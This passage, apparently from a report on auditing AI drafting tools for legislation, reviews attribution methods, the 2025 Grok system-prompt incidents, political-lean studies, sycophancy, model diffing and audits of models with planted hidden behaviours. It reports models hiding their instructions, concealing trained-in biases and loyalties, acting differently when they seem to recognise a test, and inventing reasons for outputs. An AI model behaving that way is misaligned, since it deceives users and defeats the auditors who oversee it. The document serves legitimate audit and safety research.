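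Several later methods try to improve on this. *TracLLM* (2025) is designed for very long inputs, and *TokenShapley* (2025) uses Shapley values to attribute individual words or parts of words. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) concentrates its tests on the passages that look most promising. In one comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, removing its three top-ranked passages reduced the log probability of the response by 0.917, compared with 0.802 for ContextCite's top three and 0.107 for three random passages.

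Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared four methods in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. The first column of numbers below shows how well each method predicted the effect of removing passages, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The other columns come from tests in which the model Qwen3-32B answered cybersecurity questions with six supplied passages each. They show how much of the passages' benefit to accuracy the model kept when it had only the three passages a method ranked highest, and how much it lost without those three.

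| Method | Accuracy of predicted effects | Benefit kept with only the top three | Benefit lost without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.77 to 0.97 | 78% | 19% |
| AttriBoT | 0.75 to 0.94 | 78% | 24% |
| TracLLM | 0.64 to 0.82 | 100% | 44% |
| TokenShapley | 0.11 to 0.56 | 84% | 24% |

The first measure favours ContextCite, which fits its equation to almost the same quantity. Auditors have more reason to be cautious about the gap between the last two columns. The top three passages were often enough to answer the question, yet removing them did limited damage because the remaining passages could supply the same information.

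To test the effect of existing knowledge, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on half of the supplied passages and checked whether the scores could separate those passages from the new ones. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Suppose the model behind the drafting tool had learned the association's bill in training. ContextCite might then give the uploaded copy a score near zero. That would be correct for the upload, since removing it wouldn't change the draft. But an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the association had no influence, because its text would have reached the draft through training.

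These methods also score the exact wording of the draft. If removing the bill makes the model write the same exemption in other words, the probability of the original sentence falls and the bill gets a high score, although the policy hasn't changed. ContextCite also needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial tools don't provide. For these reasons, it is most useful for picking out a few passages to test with a full counterfactual run.

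### Grok's system prompt in 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

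Grok's answers didn't establish the cause because they contradicted each other. In a reply quoted by SpaceDaily, Grok told a user that xAI had instructed it to address the topic, but in an answer to CNBC quoted by eWeek, it denied any such programming. The evidence for the cause is xAI's admission, and only xAI could compare the prompt before and after the change. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

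The causes of the July incident were harder to separate. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI told Grok over the July 4 weekend not to avoid politically incorrect claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes another new instruction, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

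According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a code update from the night before, which had brought back outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours. Its engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. They identified three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. Grok was instructed not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

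Two of these three lines don't mention politics. An auditor who only read the prompt, looking for ideological language, would probably have missed them, so lines that look harmless are worth testing too. But xAI's statement gives no counts, and outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed or whether the lines did harm only in combination.

The published instruction about political incorrectness was also in force that day. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) dates its deletion to July 9. xAI also removed the outdated code that week, so any improvement in Grok's replies afterwards wouldn't show which change caused it.

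The New York Times ran a cleaner test from outside the company, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters applied xAI's past system prompts to Grok through its API and asked 41 political questions under each. Under the July 11 prompt, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt but named the left under the July 6 prompt. Grok's business version, which lacked these instructions, gave more neutral answers.

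Varying the prompt by itself, as the Times reporters could, gives much better evidence than a change in the public chatbot over time. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that Grok first named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to fix that by morning, and the answer became low fertility rates. The timing suggests that his intervention changed the answer, but xAI could have changed several things overnight.

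The prompts also had limited effect. The Decoder reports that Grok still leaned left on social issues such as abortion, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers on those issues had moved further left. An auditor who can read a deployer's instructions therefore still can't reliably predict from them what the tool will produce.

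A deployer's preferences can also enter by routes other than the prompt. AFP found that when Grok 4 was asked whether to colonise Mars, it first looked up Musk's posts on the subject and then gave his opinion as its main answer, SpaceDaily reports. On July 15, xAI added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. In the two-by-two test, Musk's posts belong with the supplied documents, and comparing only the old and new prompts might have missed them.

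### What an auditor can do with more or less access

With full access, the auditor has the vendor's system prompt, the library, the model version, the settings and the original request, and can run the whole two-by-two test. The main danger is that the vendor hands over a cleaned-up version of its prompt. The auditor can check for this by seeing whether the supplied setup reproduces the office's earlier drafts. If eight of ten saved drafts on similar bills exempt small sites but only 5% of the reruns do, something is missing. If the model also provides output probabilities, the auditor can use context attribution to shorten the list of passages to test.

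An auditor with only the public tool can still change the request and the uploaded documents. The auditor can therefore measure what an uploaded copy of the association's bill adds, although the bill may also be in the library, where the auditor can't remove it. The hidden prompt is harder to test. If the developer sells access to the same model without the vendor's additions, the auditor can send the same request there, but any difference will reflect the vendor's prompt, library and settings together.

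An investigator can also ask the tool for bills on unrelated subjects, such as restaurant hygiene or pesticide records. An instruction to spare small operators should produce exemptions in those drafts too, whereas a model bill about data centres probably wouldn't.

The auditor can also repeat one request every week and watch for a sudden change. *Don't Change My View* (2025) develops a statistical way to detect shifts in a model's political output from its answers alone. If the share of drafts containing the exemption rose from 20% to 80% in a week, the vendor or the developer must have changed something, but the auditor couldn't tell from the answers which of them did, or why.

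An AI tool's statement that something did or didn't influence a draft is very weak evidence. Some deployers tell their models to keep the system prompt confidential, and a model can follow an instruction without mentioning it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested GPT-3.5-turbo with assigned political identities. The reasoning the model gave for its answers mentioned the assigned identity in 18% to 89% of cases, depending on the identity, and in none when the model was instructed to hide it.

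After the developer withdraws the model, people outside the company can repeat the original experiment only if the developer had released the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and someone kept a copy. Prompt logs would preserve only the inputs. The auditor can still compare saved drafts from offices that uploaded the association's bill with drafts from offices that didn't, but those offices may have wanted different things to begin with.

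A newer model can stand in for the withdrawn one, but its results are direct evidence only about itself. The auditor should therefore first give it old requests whose original drafts survive. If the newer model includes size exemptions about as often as the old one did, and responds similarly to uploaded documents, it is a reasonable proxy. If it includes size exemptions twice as often, rerunning the data-centre request can't establish what the withdrawn model would have written without the association's bill.

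## Examining what training and fine-tuning put into the model

In the invented two-by-two test, 10% of the drafts exempted small sites even without the vendor's line or the association's bill. If the exemption keeps turning up when the auditor also varies the request, the rest of the system prompt and the other documents, the model probably learned it in training.

Preferences can enter at several stages of training. Pre-training can leave a model with habits such as adding size thresholds. Developers then have people compare pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind these raters prefer, which passes on the raters' tastes or their guesses about what the employer wants. Some developers also write rules for how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and train the model to follow them. Finally, a vendor may fine-tune the model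 on documents of its own choosing. Each stage adjusts the same weights, and readers can't tell from a finished draft which stage produced a given sentence.

Outsiders can examine the stages separately only if the developer publishes the data from each one. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for OLMo 3, an open model, and also studied the pre-training data of two others. They used language models to label large samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The pre-training data contained 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The ratio was 6.3 in OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples and 4.5 in the paired answers used to teach it human preferences, although both sets contained less political text overall.

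The researchers then scored the documents and the models' answers on eight policy issues. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already about 0.91 before fine-tuning, which suggests much of a model's lean is there by the end of pre-training. But eight issues is a small sample, and the pre-training datasets also correlated with each other at 0.96 on average. A model's answers would therefore resemble a dataset it had never seen almost as closely as its own.

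Both the data and the models favoured environmental protection and opposed free-market economic policy. That general lean poorly explains an exemption that spares businesses. A tendency to copy thresholds from statutes would explain the exemption better, but a left-right score wouldn't detect that tendency.

### Measuring a default lean

Many studies of default lean give models political questionnaires, but hardly anyone uses a drafting tool that way. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, added tests based on policy writing. Twenty chat models each wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 American topics, as well as comments on 290 public figures. Rozado took 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "balanced budget". The score compares how often each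 phrase occurs:

lean = D(model, Democrats) − D(model, Republicans)

D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sources use the phrases in the same proportions and grows as they differ. All 20 models had negative scores, which means their language was closer to the Democrats'. In a second test, GPT-4o mini labelled the recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and it labelled most of each chat model's output left-leaning. Base models, which have only been pre-trained, leaned the same way but less. Their text is often incoherent, which may hide some of the lean.

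The phrase score works reasonably well on newspapers, where it correlated at 0.80 with outside ratings of bias for 48 outlets. It is less convincing for legislation, because a bill to abolish the minimum wage has to use the phrase "minimum wage". Rozado also notes that the Democrats' phrases may simply be more common in everyday English. The second test assesses content, but depends on where GPT-4o mini places the political centre.

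Different methods can give different results for the same model. Rozado's overall ranking, which also used questionnaires and the tone of comments about politicians, put GPT-4o among the most left-leaning of the 20. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had models write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, and GPT-4o was close to the economic centre but liberal on social questions. They also told each model to argue from extreme positions. Gemini 2.0 Flash then covered 67% of the political space, although its default was clearly left-wing and liberal. An auditor who shows that a tool can write an industry-friendly bill on request has therefore learned little about what it writes without such instructions.

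In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as policy briefs and speeches, and asked for neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions of each text. The models wrote a favourable text 83% to 93% of the time when asked for one, and an unfavourable text at least 97% of the time when asked for one. When asked for a neutral text, the models differed greatly. ChatGPT mostly wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok mostly wrote one-sided support on 50.

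No model wrote mostly against any proposal in the neutral version, but the prompts may be the reason. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites support. A model also did the labelling, and the researchers haven't finished checking its labels against those of human coders. The result for explicit instructions is probably more reliable because the effect is so large. It suggests that a model's default lean matters most on points the request doesn't mention. An aide who asks for a rule requiring every data centre to report will probably get one, but if the request doesn't mention small sites, the tool's defaults determine how the draft treats them.

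A model's political leaning on general questions may not carry over to specific laws. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire, and they tended to agree most with parties on the left. Eight leading models then read the official summaries of 48 real referendums and voted yes or no on each, and most agreed more with centrist parties. Grok voted no 45 times and Mistral's model 40 times, on both progressive and conservative proposals, which looks more like a bias against change than an ideology.

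However, the models may have known how the Swiss had voted, since the referendums took place between 2021 and early 2026. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision 97.9% of the time. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) also used real proposals, from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, and found a consistent centre-left lean that remained after rewording, so using specific proposals doesn't always remove the lean.

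Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, argue that ignorance of local politics is a bigger risk to legislators than ideology. They gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked for the official justification that would accompany each one. Five runs per model produced 450 texts, which another model scored from 1 to 5 for closeness to the real justification:

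| Model | Average closeness |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 |

The models did best on routine measures, such as those that implement EU directives (an average of 4.53), and worst on politically unusual ones, such as money for a particular religious institution (3.93). For the unusual measures, they made up plausible reasons.

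This design can't show that the models are unbiased. A high score means only that a model guessed the sponsor's official reasons, which a biased model could also do. The sample is also small, the scoring model never gave a score below 3, and longer texts tended to score higher. Still, the models invented reasons, which is further cause to distrust a tool's own account of why a draft contains an exemption.

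### How the apparent asker changes the answer

Most of these tests don't tell the model who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* shows how much that can matter. In April 2026, researchers gave six models the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans, and compared the answers with those of real voters. They kept the questions the same but began some versions with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

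| Who the asker claimed to be | Questions answered more like Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Claiming to be a university researcher who audits AI changed these shares by no more than five percentage points. On the study's main measure, the conservative introduction moved the answers about eight times as far as the progressive one did.

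The authors think the models already assume that the asker leans left. In a follow-up on 30 of the questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker gave no introduction, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a self-described progressive and 19% for a conservative. When the authors asked who was probably behind the questions, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic.

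Part of the eightfold gap may be a ceiling effect, since a model whose answers already match Democrats' on three-quarters of the questions can't move much further left. The models may also have treated the introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Against this, the authors point out that the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weak evidence because there were only six models and each model's shift is measured from its own baseline score, which creates some correlation automatically.

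The answers also stayed close to the default lean when the asker introduced themselves as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American". Earlier audits were therefore probably right that these models lean left under standard test conditions. But their scores depend on both the model and its assumption about who is asking, so they poorly predict the answers a Republican legislator's office would get.

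The study used multiple-choice questions, and bills may not shift by the same amount. An auditor of the invented draft can test this by repeating the data-centre request with the office described as Republican, Democratic or not at all.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Suppose the vendor had fine-tuned a commercial model on its customers' old bills. The auditor could give the same data-centre requests to the original and fine-tuned versions, with the same system prompt, documents and settings. If 12 of 200 drafts from the original and 44 of 200 from the fine-tuned version had the exemption, fine-tuning would have raised the rate from 6% to 22%, a rise of 16 points (95% interval about 9 to 23 points).

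That would isolate the effect of the vendor's training, but not the developer's. To isolate the developer's, the auditor would need the base model, which companies rarely share and which doesn't reliably follow instructions. The auditor could get around the second problem by showing the base model several complete bills followed by the title of a new one, so that it continues the pattern. But this task differs slightly from the one the aide set, which will account for some of the difference between the two models.

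Counting exemptions also finds only the changes that the auditor thought to count. Other methods search for changes that nobody has named in advance. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run ordinary web text through both versions of a model and compare the raw scores that each gives to every possible next token:

change = score after fine-tuning − score before fine-tuning

At each position, the method lists the tokens whose scores rose the most, then counts which tokens keep appearing. After a model is trained on documents about baking, the score for "cake" rises even when the text is about something else. On models with deliberately planted biases, the method found tokens related to more than a third of the biases without any targeted questions. If the vendor had trained its model heavily on the association's material, "megawatts" might stand out in the same way. One bill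 among thousands would probably leave too faint a trace to detect.

The changes such a search finds may be side effects. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two search methods on a model that researchers had fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. Both methods found real differences, such as more factual errors, but neither detected the assumption about gender.

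Some methods use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. A feature that shows up after fine-tuning isn't necessarily new, because the base model might have shown it too if it had read the same text. To account for this, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes adapting the autoencoder first to the base model reading the fine-tuning data, then to the fine-tuned model reading the original data, and last to the fine-tuned model reading the fine-tuning data. Features that appear only in the last setting are the ones likely to come from fine-tuning.

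Developers can make these comparisons throughout training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that Anthropic used such a comparison to follow how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to behave differently when it seemed to recognise a test. A drafting tool might also behave differently when it seems to recognise an audit, which is another reason to audit it with requests from real offices.

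### Audits of models with planted behaviours

When an audit of a commercial model finds nothing, nobody can be sure whether it missed something. Researchers therefore train models to have a known hidden behaviour and see whether auditors can identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 such models, covering 14 behaviours in total. These include scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

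An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses every time. The researchers counted a run as successful if any of the ten was right.

| What the agent could do | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and have the model continue many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and have the model write many varied user messages | 53.2% |
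| Chat, and write the opening words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and adjust the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that generate many varied prompts worked best, and they don't require access to the model's internals. Tools that read or change the internals helped on some models but did nothing or made things worse on others. How the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. The average was 22.2% for the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

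On models of the easiest type, the agent identified the scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in eight when it could see the model's internal features, and in 15 when it used many generated text prompts. A vendor who refuses access to the model's internals but allows thousands of test requests may therefore be giving an auditor more useful access than it seems.

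A clean result from chat alone should change an auditor's mind only slightly. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the vendor's model has a hidden slant, and that chatting would reveal it 35.5% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance is still:

(0.10 × 0.645) / (0.10 × 0.645 + 0.90) ≈ 6.7%

The real success rate could be lower because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually, as a mild habit of adding exemptions would. Access to training data can help where questioning fails. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to one politician. Auditors who questioned the model from outside found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about, but a check of the training data picked out planted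 examples.

Internal evidence is more useful for testing a specific suspicion. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models that its authors trained to promote, among other things, a fictional dessert brand. Certain internal features were far more active when the models promoted the brand, and suppressing those features stopped the promotion completely. This is good evidence that the features contributed to the behaviour. But the authors already knew which questions would trigger it, which an auditor of a commercial model usually doesn't know.

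Such evidence can also make a weak report look well supported. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 policy passages. When it received internal evidence from another model instead of notes on the passage, citations per report rose from 3.9 to 10.1, but reviewers' scores for how well the passage supported the claims fell from 4.5 to 3.3 out of 5. The reports contained nearly as many citations when Yoo substituted internal evidence from an unrelated case. A larger model might be more careful, but readers of an audit full of feature labels have reason to check whether the labels bear on the provision in question.

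### Tracing a draft to training documents

If the training data are available, the auditor can search them for the exemption. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models. It finds stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. The developers of most commercial models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search those data the same way. Exact search also has the usual weaknesses of text matching, such as missing reworded sources.

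Researchers can also use text search to study a whole topic. Ceron and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues, who collected training documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases and found a strong correlation between the positions in the documents and those the models took. Like Ceron and colleagues' own result, this is a correlation, so it can't show what a model would have written if it had been trained on different data.

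Influence functions try to estimate that. They ask how the probability of a draft would change if one training document had counted slightly more:

influence ≈ g(draft) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Here g is the direction the weights would move to make a text more probable, and H describes how sharply the model's training error curves around its current weights. If the document and the draft would move the weights the same way, the influence is positive. Unlike text search, this method can identify a document that shares no wording with the draft. For a large model, researchers have to approximate H and usually score only a selection of documents. They also need access to the weights. The formula describes the effect of slightly changing a document's emphasis in training, which may differ from the effect of removing the document.

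A more direct test may be affordable for a vendor's fine-tuning data. The auditor could ask the vendor to repeat the fine-tuning without the association's bill and then generate the drafts again. If the exemption rate falls from 22% to 7%, the bill caused most of the rise. Random variation between training runs could also change the rate, so the vendor should repeat each version several times. Retraining a large model from scratch to test one document would be far too expensive.

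Suppose a search of the developer's training data finds the association's bill, a dozen state laws with the same exemption, and a newspaper article attacking the exemption. Any of these could have made the model more likely to produce the wording, including the article, because a model can learn a sentence from a critic who quotes it. The developer may have collected them all automatically, without anyone there reading them or having a view on data centres. If the state laws had the most influence, the model has learned a common statutory pattern. That pattern could reflect the association's lobbying or the states' own reasons for sparing small sites, depending on how the laws were passed. The training data may contain nothing about that.

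## Comparing the draft with what the writer wanted

If an auditor traces the 50-megawatt exemption in the invented bill to the trade association, the aide can reply that its origin doesn't matter because the office read, agreed with and approved the draft. Some disclosure laws similarly exempt AI text that a person has reviewed.

Sign-off makes the legislator who introduces a bill accountable for all of it, including the parts an AI assistant wrote, but it is much weaker evidence of what the legislator or the aide wanted. The aide may have asked for the exemption, had no view and found it reasonable, changed their mind after reading it, or never noticed it. The sign-off looks the same in every case, so the auditor needs to know what the aide thought before seeing the draft.

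### Recording the writer's position first

The best evidence is a short note that the writer makes before opening the AI tool. The comparison then works like this:

1. The writer lists the choices the bill has to make, such as who must report and how often, and gives a position and a reason for each. "No view" is an acceptable answer.
2. The writer dates the note, gives a colleague a copy and uses the tool as usual.
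3. The auditor splits the draft into provisions and marks whether each one matches the note, fills a gap in it or contradicts it.
4. Before seeing those marks, the writer rereads the draft and points out anything that differs from the note or that nobody requested.
5. The auditor shows the writer the differences they missed, explains what each one does, and asks whether to keep it and why.

With some further invented details, the result might be:

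| Provision | Aide's note | Draft | Comparison | Noticed by the aide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Every data centre, because small sites also use local wells | Sites of 50 megawatts or more | Contradicts the note | No |
| How often | No view | Once a year | Fills a gap | Yes |
| Penalty | High enough to matter to a large company | $5,000 a day | Matches the aim, adds the amount | Yes |

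The aide approved all three provisions, but only the penalty clearly reflects something they wanted beforehand, and even its figure came from the tool. Annual reporting didn't conflict with anything the aide wanted, but the exemption did, and the aide didn't notice.

A note can't cover everything. If the aide had never thought about small sites, omitting them from the note wouldn't mean the aide opposed exempting them. The aide's note also isn't evidence of what the legislator wanted, so the legislator may need to write a separate one.

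Writing the note can also change the result. In an early experiment on AI writing assistants, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) chose not to ask people for their overall opinion before they wrote, because stating a position can commit someone to it (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). That commitment is useful if the office wants to protect its own judgement, but drafts written after such a note may show less AI influence than the office's ordinary drafts. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, now writes down his own thoughts before using AI so that he knows the original idea is his, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

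Most audits will start after the draft exists, when it is too late for the aide to write a note beforehand saying what they wanted. The best substitutes are then the request the aide typed and any emails about the bill from before the day they typed it.

### How much people change AI text before approving it

In experiments, people approve AI text with very few changes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political proposals each. For every proposal, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on either the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion.

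Participants edited the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, and most edits were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred it to the paragraph they had already written themselves, so they weren't just saving effort. In about half of those cases, they said the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. The main comparison included the participants' edits and left out cases where they had preferred their own text. On 100-point scales, AI made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions (the paper also gives 4.3) and 7.8 points more confident. It made their text seem 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative.

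Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This counts against the possibility that people's own paragraphs understated their views and the AI version was closer to what they really thought. Most writers also said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, but they approved text that did, so approval is poor evidence that a draft expresses someone's view at the right strength.

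The shifts were smaller when the model had more of the writer's own text to work from:

| What the model received | Average shift across 20 scales |
|---|---|
| Only the agreement rating | 10.5 points |
| Bullet points | 10.2 points |
| A full paragraph to "improve" | 6.0 points |
| A full paragraph to "rewrite" | 4.8 points |

Bullet points were little better than a bare number. An aide who gives a tool a list of aims may therefore have less control over the result than one who gives it a rough draft, although even a full paragraph didn't prevent the shifts.

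Röttger and colleagues then tried several remedies. They showed some of 669 new writers a pop-up about AI's effects, such as its tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme. Those writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing a version. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it.

In another study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, researchers gave the model a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance. The shift towards extremity was 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

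A method called reranking worked better. The researchers fine-tuned one model to predict how readers would rate the stance in an AI paragraph, and another to predict, from the writer's bullet points, how readers would rate the writer's own paragraph. The writing assistant produced several candidate paragraphs, and the program calculated this for each:

gap = |candidate's predicted stance − 50| − |writer's predicted stance − 50|

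The program multiplied the size of the gap by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme than the writer and by 0.448 otherwise, then chose the candidate with the lowest result. Suppose the writer's own text would score 70. A candidate at 80 has a gap of 10 and a result of 6.9, while one at 62 has a gap of −8 and a result of 3.6, so the program picks the milder paragraph. The formula measures only distance from the middle, so a candidate at 30, on the opposite side of the issue but as far from the middle as 70, would get the best possible result, zero. That may rarely matter when the model is working from the writer's own reasons, but a check on legislation would have to account for which side the text takes.

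Reranking cut the shift from 7.4 points to 3.4. However, writers then preferred the AI text in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, probably because the paragraphs also lost some of their added clarity and confidence. A company that trains its tool to produce whatever users like best therefore has little reason to fix the problem. An auditor also can't infer that a draft is faithful from the writer's enthusiasm for it.

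Colleagues who review the text may be swayed as well. In another experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further than human-written ones. Nearly all of that difference came from the paragraphs that AI had changed most.

### When a request to revise changes the argument

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested whether writers can avoid these problems by finishing a text first and asking AI only to tidy it. The researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after receiving feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and feedback to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to compare the models' revisions with the students' own.

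The researchers represented every draft as an embedding and measured how far each revision moved it. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions. The models' revisions were larger and all moved the essays in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the human essays. This happened even when they asked the models for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

Embeddings also react to style, so a large shift doesn't prove that the argument changed. The examples are more convincing. One student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the reason, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, which no longer followed. It also removed "perhaps".

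The expert feedback may explain some of these changes, because it covered claims and evidence as well as wording. A model that received it with a request to correct grammar had mixed instructions. Still, an office can't assume that a request to fix the grammar will leave a bill's thresholds and exceptions unchanged. It should compare the versions word by word, which is easy when it has both.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all and 27 relied on it heavily. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 30% to about 51%, for example.

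The heavy users had chosen to rely on AI, so random assignment doesn't rule out existing differences between the groups in this comparison. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and might have written neutral essays anyway. Compared with the control group, the heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them, so we evidently can't infer from writers' satisfaction that they think a text sounds like them.

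### Why AI text can be both more neutral and more extreme

The two studies used very different tasks, which may explain why AI made essays more neutral in one and writers more extreme in the other. Röttger and colleagues gave the model a position on a specific proposal to argue for. Abdulhai and colleagues posed an open question, and people could ask for an essay without telling the model what they thought.

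The studies also measured different things. In the trial about money, a language model classified essays as for, against or neutral, and the researchers compared different groups of people. Röttger and colleagues had human readers rate how extreme each writer seemed, and compared two texts from the same person. If a paragraph changed from mild to firm support, it would count as more extreme in their study but stay in the same category in the money trial.

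The most likely explanation is that models tend to hedge unless someone gives them a position, which they then argue emphatically. Neither study tested this directly. If it also holds for bills, an aide who asks for "a balanced bill on data centres" may get compromises that nobody in the office chose, and one who asks for strict reporting may get a stricter bill than they wanted. An auditor should therefore look for departures from the writer's note in both directions.

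### Assistants that change the writer's opinion

A draft can also change what the writer wants. Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested continuations, with hidden instructions that made it argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their sentences. They still wrote 63% of their sentences without any suggested text. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount the other way.

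Most participants didn't notice that their assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10% of those whose assistant agreed with them thought so, compared with 30% of those whose assistant disagreed. At most about a third of either group said the assistant had influenced their argument.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by analysing 1,291 of those writing sessions and interviewing 19 other people right after a similar task. Many interviewees had stopped asking themselves what they thought about the topic and started asking whether they agreed with the suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another admitted drifting from a neutral position but was fine with it because they could have changed the text at any time. They did have that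 control, but only over the suggestions they saw.

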